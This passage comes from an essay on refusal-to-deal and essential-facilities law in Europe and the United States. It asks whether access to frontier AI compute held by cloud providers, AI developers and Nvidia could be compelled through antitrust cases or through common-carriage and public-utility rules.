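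Microsoft had refused to give makers of competing server software the technical information their products needed to work smoothly with Windows. In *Microsoft* (2007) the General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, relaxed the conditions in two ways. It interpreted "all competition" as all effective competition, so the condition was met even though rivals survived in a few niches. It also accepted harm to technical development instead of requiring proof that the refusal had blocked an identifiable new product. Microsoft had to write up some of the information because it did not yet exist in a form outsiders could use.

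### Cases outside the strict test

For applicants, the more important change has been to the range of cases *Bronner* covers. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the company already had a regulatory duty to open its local telephone lines to competitors, and the Commission accused it of offering access on unfair terms. The Court of Justice did not require proof that the lines were indispensable. An order to improve the terms interferes less with a company's freedom than an order to start dealing with a rival, and a company that already has to give access has no freedom to refuse. Kloub and Daïnesi Signoret call delay and unreasonable terms a "constructive refusal to deal". The facts of *Slovak Telekom* resemble those of *Trinko*, but the U.S. Supreme Court treated the regulator's involvement as a reason for restraint in applying antitrust law, while in Europe the regulatory duty made the antitrust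 case easier to prove.

*Google Shopping* (2024) extended this reasoning to discrimination. Google displayed its own price-comparison service more favourably in its search results than competing services. Those competitors already appeared in the results and wanted equal treatment, so the remedy did not have to create new access. The law firm Linklaters reads the judgment as distinguishing between two kinds of conduct, refusing access and giving it on discriminatory terms. That distinction has to depend on whether access already exists, because every vertically integrated owner that refuses a rival still supplies itself. If that alone counted as discrimination, *Bronner* would have no effect. The Commission also accepts that companies commonly favour their own products and that no general rule forbids this, even for dominant companies.

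*Android Auto* went further, because it involved an outright refusal. Google's Android Auto displays phone apps on a car's screen, and developers use Google's templates to adapt their apps to it. In 2018 the energy group Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving electric-car chargers, and asked Google to make it compatible. Google refused, at first because only media and messaging apps had templates, and later citing security and limited resources. Google's own navigation apps, Google Maps and Waze, already worked on Android Auto. The Italian competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

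Google would probably have won under *Bronner*, since JuicePass could operate commercially without Android Auto. But according to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a press release on the ruling of 25 February 2025, the strict test did not apply because Google had developed the platform for third parties to use, not solely for its own business. Enel therefore did not need to show that Android Auto was indispensable. It was enough that access would make the app more attractive and that the refusal could hinder competition, even if JuicePass and its competitors had kept growing without access.

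Google could still defend itself by showing that a suitable template would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or that building one was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to develop the template within a reasonable period and could charge a fee that covered the actual cost and gave it an appropriate benefit. When the case returned to Italy, the country's highest administrative court upheld the authority's decision. According to *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine*, the Italian judges relied partly on an internal document suggesting that Google had excluded the app as a matter of policy rather than for security reasons.

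### *Lukoil*

Ten months later, in *Lukoil Bulgaria and Lukoil Neftohim Burgas* (Case C-245/24, 18 December 2025), the Court considered access to a network that its owner had not built. The Lukoil group had bought the three pipelines and seven oil depots and terminals from the Bulgarian state in 1999. The national competition authority found that Lukoil had refused other fuel producers and importers access between 2016 and 2021, and imposed fines totalling about €100 million. It argued that Lukoil could not rely on *Bronner* because public money had paid for the infrastructure.

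The Court disagreed that public funding was decisive. According to the Court of Justice's *Monthly case law digest* (2026), the strict *Bronner* test can protect a company that bought a public facility, or obtained exclusive rights to it, on two conditions. The sale or transfer must have taken place in circumstances that ensured competitive pricing and terms, and the company must have full autonomy to decide who gets access. If a law or contract forbids the company to turn others away, the test does not apply, however much it paid or later invested.

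Lukoil may therefore still lose the case even if it has won the argument about public money. Christian Bergqvist, a competition lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, reports in Wolters Kluwer's *Lukoil I* that the terms of the 1999 sale required Lukoil to give third parties access. If the Bulgarian court finds that this obligation took away Lukoil's freedom to refuse access, the authority will not have to prove that the facilities were indispensable. A government that sells or finances infrastructure can secure the same result by requiring third-party access in the contract.

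Pablo Ibáñez Colomo objects in *What Lukoil means for the refusal to deal doctrines* (Chillin'Competition, 2026) that the ruling no longer fits the usual reason for protecting owners. If the state has already paid for a facility, forced sharing cannot have discouraged anyone from building it. He points out that the Commission demands wholesale access in return for state aid to broadband networks. He is right about the original construction, but a buyer in a competitive sale pays partly for the right to exclude others. If courts took that right away after the sale, bidders for the next public facility would offer less. That is a good reason for the Court to insist on a competitive price, although this requirement protects the purchase of existing assets more than the creation of new ones.

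### Reserved and opened facilities

The Commission now distinguishes between these cases in its enforcement policy. According to the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, it adopted its first guidelines on exclusionary abuses on 3 September 2026 and withdrew its 2009 guidance. The new guidelines took effect in October. The Commission uses the term "refusal to supply" only for cases where a dominant company owns an input that it developed solely for its own use and denies another company access. In those cases, the input must be indispensable, and the refusal must be capable of eliminating all effective competition from the company denied access.

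An input is indispensable only if the applicant cannot realistically and viably duplicate it, get an equivalent elsewhere, or enter or survive in the market without it. The time needed to build a duplicate counts, which may help an applicant in a fast-moving industry. Even a worse substitute normally defeats the claim.

The Commission treats other ways of withholding an input as "access restrictions". It must then show that the company departed from competition on the merits and that its conduct could exclude competitors, but not that the input was indispensable. One example is a company that developed an input for others to use and then denies it to some of them. Another is a dominant supplier that cuts off an existing customer with whom it competes, even though the customer's orders were ordinary. Slow replies and a failure to set fair, transparent terms can also count. These guidelines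 do not bind the courts, and the law firm Freshfields complains that the Commission has stressed the case law that makes intervention easier. On platforms developed for third parties, though, the Commission follows *Android Auto* closely.

The economic case for the distinction depends on what the owner expected when it invested. The concern in *Trinko* that forced sharing discourages investment applies most directly to a company that builds a facility for its own use. A company that builds for outsiders has spent part of its investment on serving them and often gains when more of them arrive. In *Android Auto*, the Court reasoned that ordering such a company to admit another outsider would not fundamentally alter its economic model.

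This reasoning is stronger in some cases than in others. Suppose two companies each spend €100 million on a facility and expect it to bring in €130 million. The first expects all of this from its own exclusive use. If it is ordered to admit a rival, that income falls to €90 million and it collects €5 million in fees, so it receives €95 million and loses money on the facility. The second expects €60 million from its own use and €70 million from outsiders' fees. If it admits one more outsider that pays €5 million and takes €2 million of its sales, it gains €3 million. But if the newcomer takes €40 million of its sales, the second company also ends up with €95 million.

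Openness is thus only a rough guide to the owner's harm, which depends on how much business the newcomer takes from it and how much the newcomer pays for access. Owners seldom refuse customers who would leave them better off, so newcomers who would leave the owner worse off are probably overrepresented in the disputes that reach court.

*A Landmark Judgment* raises a related objection. The rivals in *Slovak Telekom* and *Google Shopping* already had some access, but Google had never admitted JuicePass to Android Auto. An owner that has chosen to deal with some outsiders has not agreed to deal with every competitor. Linklaters, writing about the advisory opinion that the Court later largely followed, adds that platforms are open to varying degrees and that more apps do not always make a platform better. The Court answers that an owner can still charge for access and refuse for good technical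 reasons. This meets some of the concern, although an appropriate fee may not make up for the sales the owner loses to the newcomer.

It can also be hard to tell which kind of facility a company has. The first iPhone did not run outside developers' apps, and Amazon sold goods for years before it opened its marketplace to other sellers. The Court looks at the owner's purpose in developing the facility and treats existing access as evidence of that purpose. Yet Mediaprint's delivery scheme already carried one newspaper from another publisher, *Wirtschaftsblatt*, which also bought printing and kiosk distribution from the group. The broadcasters in *Magill* let newspapers print their listings free of charge. If admitting a few outsiders were enough to make a facility open, the *Bronner* test would not have applied in *Bronner* itself. The better reading is that serving outsiders must have been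 part of the purpose from the start, but the Court has not said how large a part.

Like the American emphasis on a previous course of dealing, the rule may discourage owners from giving outsiders access. The danger is probably greatest where outsiders bring in little money, because a company that earns billions from them is unlikely to turn them all away just to keep a legal defence.

Commentators disagree about whether the distinction should apply outside digital platforms. According to a law-firm note on LexBlog, platform owners are coming to have weaker protection than owners of physical infrastructure. *A Landmark Judgment* argues for confining *Android Auto* to platforms but acknowledges that the Court's reasoning is not limited to them. The Commission's guidelines also extend beyond platforms, because they define an input to include goods, services, infrastructure and networks. If the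 distinction applies that broadly, a cloud open to paying customers looks more like Android Auto, while a company's private cluster looks more like Mediaprint's delivery scheme.

A practical reason for caution about the broad reading is that another app on Android Auto takes no space from the existing apps, unlike a new customer in a full pipeline or data centre. The Court listed security, integrity and technical impossibility as defences for Google, and had no reason to consider a platform that had run out of room. Mediaprint did plead a lack of capacity in 1998, but the Court never ruled on it because Oscar Bronner lost on indispensability.

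## Does frontier compute meet the legal tests?

Frontier compute probably fails both the American and the European tests currently, mainly because no cloud provider owns enough of it to count as a monopolist. Nvidia comes closer, at least in the market for accelerators. European law would be fairly favorable to an applicant that could prove dominance, because public clouds exist to serve outside customers.

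Some legal scholars think an access claim is stronger. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that parts of the AI supply chain could qualify as essential facilities. Kamila Benzina had made the argument for cloud computing in general in *Cloud Infrastructure-as-a-Service as an Essential Facility* (2019). Her definition requires only that competitors need the facility and cannot economically duplicate it. It omits monopoly control, refusal of access and the feasibility of providing access, which a plaintiff would have the most trouble proving.

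### Who would the monopolist be?

A developer that needs a very large block of connected chips can approach only a handful of suppliers, chiefly the five hyperscalers. If they all refuse, the effect on the developer may be much the same as if a single monopolist had refused. The Supreme Court treated many owners as one in *Terminal Railroad*, but those owners had bought the crossings through a jointly owned company. The hyperscalers have no such company, and American courts have generally refused to combine the market shares of competitors that have not agreed to act together. European law requires links or tacit coordination before treating competitors as jointly dominant, and the hyperscalers' public behaviour suggests the opposite, since they compete for the same large AI customers.

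No hyperscaler is large enough on its own to count as a monopolist or a dominant firm. Google, the largest, has about a quarter of the world's AI compute. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand thought 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was plainly too little. American lawyers still use those figures as a rough guide. The European Commission considers dominance unlikely below a 40% market share.

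Benzina used 2017 figures from the research firm Gartner, which put Amazon's share of the world market for rented cloud infrastructure at 51.8%. She expected the market to become an oligopoly or even a duopoly. But Amazon's share had fallen to 45% by 2019 and 39% by 2021. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research centre usually sceptical of antitrust intervention, cited these later Gartner figures in its 2023 comments to the Federal Trade Commission.

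ICLE also measured the market's concentration with a standard index that adds up the squares of the companies' shares. The result was 2,462 at most, and 1,706 if the smaller companies were all tiny. Both figures indicate a "moderately concentrated" market under the 2010 American merger guidelines, but the higher one indicates a "highly concentrated" market under the 2023 guidelines, which set that threshold at 1,800. The shares include ordinary web hosting and data storage, so they are weak evidence of who can supply 30,000 connected accelerators.

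A plaintiff would therefore propose a narrower market, such as the newest chips or the largest clusters. Economists usually test a proposed market by asking whether a company that controlled all of it would profit from raising prices by about 5%. Suppose large clusters rent for $2.50 per chip-hour and cost $1.50 to run. A 5% increase would raise the company's margin from $1 to $1.125 per chip-hour, so it would be profitable unless the company lost more than about 11% of its business. If it would lose more than that to smaller clusters or older chips, the proposed market is too narrow.

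The evidence on switching is mixed. Anthropic uses Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's accelerators interchangeably, according to Sozai's podcast summary *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, but this took heavy investment in its own compilers and scheduling software. A start-up whose code runs only on Nvidia chips has fewer options. Cloud providers negotiate large contracts one by one, so they could charge that start-up more than they charge Anthropic. American agencies accept a separate market for customers whom suppliers can target with higher prices, so a plaintiff could argue that such start-ups form one.

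The newest chips might also form a market of their own if older ones cannot do the same work. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, Nesov calls Google's TPUs a "crucial resource". He expected that without gigawatts of them, OpenAI could not serve the next size of model to all its users until about 2028 or 2029. If he is right, Google has had something its rivals could not replace for a year or two. But this is one commenter's forecast, and Google had already supplied TPUs to Anthropic.

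If the market is defined as only the largest clusters, its leader will always have a very high share. But the record for the largest single data centre rises so quickly that the company leading when a rival files a complaint may be well behind by the trial. Under European guidelines, high shares count for less in markets that change this fast.

Nvidia is a more plausible monopolist. It supplied about two-thirds of the computing power shipped in late 2025, or more than 80% if Google's TPU chips are excluded because Google uses many of them itself. The Commission would probably find Nvidia dominant at either share if it lasted. An American court might find monopoly power at the higher share, but Nvidia would argue that TPUs should be counted because they compete with its chips whenever Google rents them out.

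### Building or renting a substitute

Training a frontier model may take less compute than the size of the largest sites suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks, according to a forum post that cites a clarification on Twitter (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A commenter on the post guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

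Running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, about 32,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. That is 70 million chip-hours, or $175 million at $2.50 an hour. Building a cluster of that size would cost about $1.6 billion at New Carlisle's price per H100-equivalent, less than a twentieth of the cost of New Carlisle. Specialised GPU clouds can work on that scale. Jonathan Barnett's *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts that CoreWeave signed an $11.9 billion deal with OpenAI in March 2025. These figures would help a defendant in an essential facilities case.

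A plaintiff would answer that counting only the final training run leaves out the experiments that show developers which training methods work, which use much of their compute. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic has described it as "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". Karthik Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) uses a simple model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a company with as many researchers as its rival but a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35% of the rival's pace. It would need about six and a half times as many researchers to match the rival's pace by hiring alone. The exponents are assumptions, but the model illustrates how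 a developer could afford the final run and still fall behind.

Anthropic may also train models more efficiently than its competitors do. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company thinks so, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A newcomer without Anthropic's methods would then need more compute for the same result, though outsiders cannot tell how much more.

The evidence on market entry is slightly better for the defendants. Specialised clouds have grown quickly, but the share of the world's AI compute held outside the hyperscalers fell from 37% to 29% between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Specialised clouds also buy most of their chips from Nvidia, so they offer an alternative to Amazon or Microsoft but not to Nvidia.

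In 2023, ICLE estimated that training Meta's largest language model would have cost $2.4 million at Amazon's rental prices, using 2,048 chips for three weeks, and pointed out that many large technology companies could afford that. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes nearly 70 times as many chip-hours, even on faster chips. Large technology companies may still be able to afford such a run, but many start-ups cannot.

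How much this matters depends on the legal test. Benzina relies on the 1977 decision about the Washington football stadium, in which the court said that a facility need not be indispensable if duplicating it is economically infeasible and losing access to it is a severe handicap. This test is easier to meet than the one in *Bronner*. But she applies it mainly to small and medium-sized businesses that cannot afford their own data centres. These businesses can rent from Microsoft if Amazon refuses them, and an American court would count a competing supplier as an adequate alternative.

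Under *Bronner*, the court would consider whether a company about as large as the incumbent could build its own cluster. Five hyperscalers have each built enormous ones, so it would be very hard to argue that such a company could not. The applicant's best reply is that building takes too long, and the Commission's new guidelines take time into account. If a site takes two years to build and the record keeps doubling every seven months, it will be about ten times as high when the site opens. A cluster that was adequate when the company ordered it could be of little use by then.

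### Rivals as customers

Owners of frontier compute supply their rivals on a very large scale. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, both of which develop competing models, and it has leased Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre of another rival, xAI. OpenAI has bought capacity from Google Cloud, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, less than a twentieth of what it now spends in a quarter. Anthropic owned almost none of its compute, so it could hardly have grown this much if the owners had been trying to deny it capacity.

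These deals do not prove that nobody is refused, because the leading developers have money and several suppliers to choose from. If a start-up asked for 20,000 accelerators and got no reply, there would be no contract to study, and there is no public register of rejected requests.

Microsoft's former exclusivity over OpenAI is also a poor example of denied access, because it restricted the customer. OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud, but that did not in itself stop other developers from renting there. According to Barnett, the two companies replaced exclusivity in January 2025 with a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer Microsoft its cloud business before going elsewhere, and dropped that right in October.

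Barnett regards such partnerships as an efficient division of labour. Microsoft supplied the money and computing capacity, OpenAI supplied the expertise, and venture capitalists might never have financed a project so expensive and risky. He argues that critics must name another realistic way an independent developer could have entered the market as quickly. He warns that if regulators block these partnerships, only the large platforms may be able to develop frontier models.

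That is a good argument against banning partnerships but a weaker justification for exclusivity, which OpenAI managed without after 2025. The change also came while American and European authorities were examining the partnership, so competition alone may not explain it. Barnett has strong evidence that supply is open to OpenAI, but little evidence about developers without its bargaining power.

A supplier can also harm a rival without refusing to sell to it. It might promise all of the next year's deliveries to one developer, so that others would still have a formal right to buy but would find nothing available. A cloud provider might also serve its own lab first. If new chips do two and a half times as much work per dollar as the old ones, and the provider's lab gets the first six months' supply, a rival with the same budget gets only 40% as much computing as the lab during that time.

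The price can have the same effect. Benzina worried that Amazon could charge Netflix more for cloud services than Amazon's own video service paid. ICLE cites the same relationship as evidence of healthy competition, because Netflix chose Amazon's cloud even though the two compete in video, and kept its own delivery network. Both can be right, because Amazon had a reason to squeeze Netflix and Netflix had enough alternatives to take the risk. If Amazon had done so, Netflix would have had no US antitrust claim over price alone under *linkLine*. In Europe, the Court of Justice held in *TeliaSonera* (2011) that a dominant company's price squeeze can be an abuse even if the input is not indispensable.

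### When the cluster is full

A cloud provider with a full cluster cannot add a customer without taking capacity from another user, whereas AT&T could connect MCI's customers without disconnecting anyone else. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accelerators, with 60,000 reserved by customers and 40,000 used by its own lab. If a developer wins an access order for 20,000, the provider has to break contracts with its customers, halve its lab's capacity, or give the developer priority when new chips arrive.

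An American court would probably reject the first two options, since *MCI* leaves open a defence of lack of capacity and did not deprive AT&T of the use of its own lines. Priority for new chips is more realistic. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year had been added within the previous twelve months. A provider with no spare capacity in March may have plenty to allocate by September, which should weaken its defence. The court would still have to decide who gets the new chips first, the sort of supervision Areeda thought judges should avoid.

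European law has a precedent for shortages. During the oil crisis of 1973–74, BP cut its deliveries to ABG, a Dutch buying group, much more sharply than its deliveries to regular customers, and the European Commission found that BP had abused its dominant position. In *BP v Commission* (1978), the Court of Justice annulled that decision because ABG was only an occasional customer, and treating it equally would have meant less oil for buyers with contracts. The ruling would weaken a new AI developer's claim to compute during a shortage, because a new developer is not yet anyone's regular customer. It does not settle whether a supplier may also put its own lab ahead of regular customers.

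### Four refusals

American judges have made the *Aspen Skiing* exception hard to use. Alex Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, takes a three-part test from *FTC v. Facebook*, a federal district court decision. The monopolist must have dealt with the rival before, voluntarily and presumably at a profit. It must still sell the product to similar customers. Its refusal to deal must suggest that it gave up short-term profit for an anticompetitive purpose, which the court said must be the only conceivable explanation.

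**A public cloud refuses one rival developer.** The developer loses in the United States because the cloud has no monopoly and other clouds sell similar capacity. Even against a monopolist, a newcomer that had never been a customer would fail the *Facebook* test. Slawson thinks the claim would be easy to win if a dominant Microsoft cut off every AI customer except OpenAI while it had spare capacity it could have sold at a profit. If Microsoft instead moved the capacity to its own lab and the lab's models improved substantially, he thinks Microsoft would win just as easily. The claim also fails in Europe because the cloud is not dominant. If it were, the developer would probably not have to prove that the cloud is indispensable, because the provider built it for outside customers. The provider's main defence would then be a lack of capacity.

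**A cloud provider serves the rival but gives its own lab new chips first.** The rival has almost no claim under American law, because it already has access and *Trinko* gives it no right to equally good access. A European claim against a dominant provider is possible under *Google Shopping*, but the rival would need evidence that the delay could exclude it from the market and was not ordinary competition. A provider that financed the chips for its own research would have a reasonable defense.

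**A developer never rents out its private cluster.** The owner is safest from a claim in this case. It has no previous course of dealing and no similar customers, so an American claim fails two parts of the *Facebook* test. In Europe, the applicant would have to meet the full *Bronner* test because the owner developed the cluster solely for itself, and that would be hard when the applicant could rent from a public cloud instead. A developer that leases out spare capacity, as xAI has done, is slightly less protected, though one lease probably does not turn a private cluster into an open one.

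**A chip designer rations chips among clouds.** Dominance is easiest to show here, but a cloud that receives too few chips would struggle with other parts of its claim. If Nvidia sells every chip it can get made, shifting chips from one cloud to another does not reduce its profit, so the cloud cannot show that Nvidia sacrificed any. The essential facilities doctrine also protects competitors, and most clouds are mainly Nvidia's customers. Google and Amazon do design rival chips, though, and Nvidia has competed with clouds by renting their servers and leasing them to AI developers, as Slawson notes. A cloud would have a better claim if Nvidia reserved chips for buyers that avoided AMD's or Google's, because that would be a conditional refusal. Barnett mentions reports in 2024 that the Justice Department was investigating Nvidia's sales practices. In Europe, a regular customer could bring a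 serious claim if Nvidia stopped filling its ordinary orders, especially if the customer competed with Nvidia, but Nvidia could rely on *BP* against an occasional buyer.

| Case | American law | European law | Evidence that would help the applicant most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public cloud refuses one rival developer | Fails: no monopoly, and other clouds are available | Fails on dominance; otherwise a good claim unless the cloud is full | Dominance and unused capacity |
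| A cloud serves the rival but gives its own lab new chips first | Fails: the rival has access | Fails on dominance; otherwise possible but difficult | Internal documents showing a plan to hold the rival back |
| A developer never rents out its private cluster | Fails | Fails: the cluster is not indispensable | A law or contract that already requires access |
| A chip designer rations chips among clouds | Weak, unless buyers must avoid rival chips | Possible: dominance is likely, but the shortage is a defence | Smaller allocations for clouds that buy from competitors |

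### Compute neutrality

Slawson expects most real disputes to fall between his two easy examples. A dominant cloud provider might take capacity from rivals and give it to its own lab, whose models then barely improve. The provider could still say it had hoped for a bigger improvement, and under *Facebook* that would probably be enough. He therefore wants legislators to require what he calls "compute neutrality". Suppliers would have to allocate compute as if their only aim were to get the best return from selling it, without regard to the interests of their own labs or partners.

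To that end, Slawson would let a rival sue even if the supplier had never dealt with it. The rival would need clear and convincing evidence that predation was one of the supplier's motives, but would no longer have to show that it was the only conceivable one. The high standard of proof makes this change less radical, since most civil plaintiffs need only show that their account is more likely than not. Slawson would also limit the length of contracts in which a developer pays for compute by giving the supplier exclusive use of its model, because regulators can hardly tell whether such a price is fair.

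The weak point is proving motive. Slawson wants developers to disclose their test results and training compute so that regulators can notice when a supplier keeps giving compute to a model that has stopped improving. But progress can be hard to see. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of capabilities, they scored 130, 133 and 140. A regulator that looked only at the loss would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic was wasting compute.

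Test results would have shown the improvement in that case, but they would not show whether a failed experiment had been worth trying. A supplier that favours its own lab can nearly always describe the extra chips as research. A flat duty to treat the lab like any other customer would be easier to enforce, because nobody would have to prove why the supplier broke the rule. In 2019, Benzina reached a similar conclusion about cloud computing. She thought antitrust suits were too slow and expensive for small companies, and looked to public utility law for rules on nondiscriminatory access.

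## Common carriage and the duty to serve

A common carrier is a business that must by law serve anyone who asks, on reasonable terms and without undue discrimination. Legislatures usually impose the duty on a whole class of businesses in advance, so a customer does not have to prove that a company is a monopolist or that its refusal harmed competition. The duty also protects every customer, whereas the essential facilities doctrine protects only rivals. A university that wanted 500 accelerators for biology research could rely on common carriage but would have no essential facilities claim, because it does not compete with the cloud provider.

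### From inns to railways

English courts applied the duty to serve to innkeepers, ferrymen, carriers and blacksmiths. An innkeeper with a free room could not turn away a traveller who was able to pay. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali 2025) traces such rules back to at least the Roman Empire. Few inns were monopolies in the antitrust sense, but a traveller who arrived after dark could not easily find another.

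The U.S. Supreme Court applied the idea to modern industry in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Illinois had capped the price of storing grain in Chicago, where nine firms controlled the fourteen large grain elevators and agreed on their rates each year. The operators of one elevator argued that the cap deprived them of their property without due process. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that owners who put property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control over it. Illinois could regulate a market with nine firms, more than the five hyperscalers, so the lack of a single dominant cloud provider would not stop a legislature from regulating compute, even though it defeats most antitrust claims.

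Congress imposed the duty on railways in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas et al., 2025) reports that railways had given Standard Oil secret rebates of up to 50% while farmers and small businesses paid full price. The Act required "reasonable and just" charges, prohibited undue preferences and made railways publish their rates. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission could not set future rates. The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the commission that power.

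The Hepburn Act also barred railways from carrying most goods they produced, owned or had an interest in, with an exception for timber. Several railways owned coal mines and so had a reason to favour them over other mines. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes the ban as covering goods from any company in which the railway had a stake. The Supreme Court read it more narrowly in *United States v. Delaware & Hudson Co.* (1909), holding that a railway could carry a separate company's coal even if it owned shares in that company. Another railway set up an affiliate to buy its coal before shipment, and the government was still challenging that arrangement in the Supreme Court in 1915.

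### Who holds themselves out to the public?

At common law, the duty to serve applies to businesses that hold themselves out as willing to serve the public. A haulier that works for a few customers under negotiated contracts is a private carrier and can refuse the next customer. In *NARUC v. FCC* (1976), a case about mobile radio, a federal appeals court held that a company is not a common carrier if it decides case by case whether and on what terms to deal. A company with a specialised service can still be a common carrier, as long as it offers the service to everyone who can use it.

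Public clouds partly meet this test. They rent small numbers of accelerators at posted prices to almost any business that can pay, but they negotiate individual contracts for the large blocks needed for frontier training. Most of the capacity that would-be frontier developers want therefore falls outside the test, which mainly covers the small rentals that are already easiest to get.

A developer's private cluster fails the test altogether. The closest precedent is probably the *Pipe Line Cases* (1914), which arose because the Hepburn Act had also made oil pipelines common carriers. Standard Oil's pipelines carried only oil they had first bought from the well owners, so the company argued that they were private. The Supreme Court held that Congress could make them carry other companies' oil, since they already took in oil from nearly everyone. It exempted the Uncle Sam Oil Company, which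 moved oil only from its own wells to its own refinery. A developer that trains only its own models resembles that company. SpaceX, which also rents capacity to rivals, is harder to classify.

A statute can replace the common-law test with its own definition. Ramzanali's draft bill would cover any company that offers computing infrastructure, or a platform for building software on it, as a cloud service. The bill excludes fully private clouds to make the law easier to administer, and Ramzanali acknowledges that a company such as Meta could still combine its own compute with its own models. The bill uses the US government's standard definition of cloud computing, which describes a shared pool of resources that customers can obtain quickly with little involvement from the provider. A five-year lease of an entire data centre may not fit that description. Congress would need broader wording to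 cover frontier training.

### What the duties would require of a compute provider

A duty to serve all comers has always depended on capacity. An innkeeper whose rooms were full could turn travellers away, and a cloud provider whose cluster was full would not have to evict anyone. When accelerators became available, though, the provider would have to consider every customer with a lawful use and the means to pay, and apply the same credit and security checks to each. Nie and colleagues want such a rule partly because Amazon cut off the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Carriers have also had special rules for dangerous goods, and similar rules would matter for a customer that planned to train a hazardous model.

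Ramzanali's bill would prohibit discrimination in access among "similarly situated" users, but it contains no separate duty to serve. For example, a provider that rented accelerators only in blocks of 50,000 would treat all start-ups equally but exclude nearly all of them. Traditional common carriage would at least let a regulator ask whether that minimum was reasonable.

The duty to publish prices would change the market more. Railways had to file their rates and charge exactly what they had filed. Ramzanali would make providers post all their prices, and would also ban free credits and discounts for volume or committed spending. Such discounts can favour some customers unfairly, but they can also reflect lower costs. A provider that rents out accelerators for $2 an hour and expects to fill 60% of the hours would earn $1.20 per available hour. It would earn more from a customer who paid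 for every hour over four years, even at a 25% discount, or $1.50 an hour. Railway regulators generally accepted lower rates for full carloads, so a flat ban would be stricter than the historical rule.

Published prices can also help a small group of suppliers avoid competing. When Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that ready-mixed concrete companies actually charged, prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, according to a 1997 study by Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard. Reporting prices confidentially to a regulator would reduce this danger, but customers could no longer check for themselves that they were paying the same price as everyone else.

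The draft bill's equal-treatment rule would cover a cloud provider's in-house labs and any customer in which the provider has invested or with which it has a partnership. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, Alphabet has held about 14% of Anthropic, and Microsoft invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, so some of the largest customers would count as affiliates. The bill would prohibit providers from favouring them when supply is short.

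Equal prices alone would do little for rivals. If Google charged DeepMind the outside price for TPUs, the money would move from one part of Alphabet to another, and DeepMind could keep as many chips as before. A regulator would also have to look at quantities and delivery dates. Railway law offers a precedent. When coal cars were scarce, railways set aside cars for their own fuel before dividing the rest among the mines. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made them count those cars in the division. Under a similar rule, a provider could not set aside 40,000 accelerators for its own lab and then divide only the remainder fairly.

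Continuity of service means that a utility often needs a regulator's permission to withdraw and must meet reliability standards while it operates. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how human error caused outages at both Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in October 2025, cutting some people off from their bank accounts and taking down an airline's website. Under the same duty, a compute provider might have to keep backup capacity, give notice before ending a contract and let a training run finish.

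But continuity can conflict with service to all comers. If existing customers had a right to renew their contracts, newcomers could be shut out of a full cluster indefinitely and could compete only for new capacity. If they had no such right, a developer could lose its cluster to a newcomer halfway through a research programme. The law would have to favour one group or the other, or set a period after which capacity is offered to everyone again.

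### Nondiscrimination or separation

Structural separation prohibits a company from owning both a facility and a business that competes with the facility's customers. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer it to nondiscrimination rules because a regulator can see fairly easily whether a company is in the prohibited business. Enforcing nondiscrimination requires constant monitoring of prices and service, or complaints from customers who may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman still regard the two as complementary, since an independent cloud provider could overcharge or choose its customers arbitrarily.

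The coal cases suggest that separation is harder to enforce than it sounds. Lawmakers must define what counts as owning the other business, and companies will restructure to avoid that definition. Ramzanali's draft treats a 25% holding as control, a threshold Alphabet's stake in Anthropic would not reach. The draft also prohibits a "beneficial interest", which it defines to include access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to influence strategic decisions. Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic might well meet that definition, but confirming this would require examining the contracts.

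Separation could also give Google a reason to stop renting out compute. Because the draft covers only companies that offer cloud services, Google could keep DeepMind by closing its cloud to outsiders. Google is unlikely to do this because it would lose an enormous business, but a smaller owner with spare capacity might. SpaceX could stop leasing to Anthropic and keep the chips for its own models. A nondiscrimination rule would create a weaker version of the same incentive.

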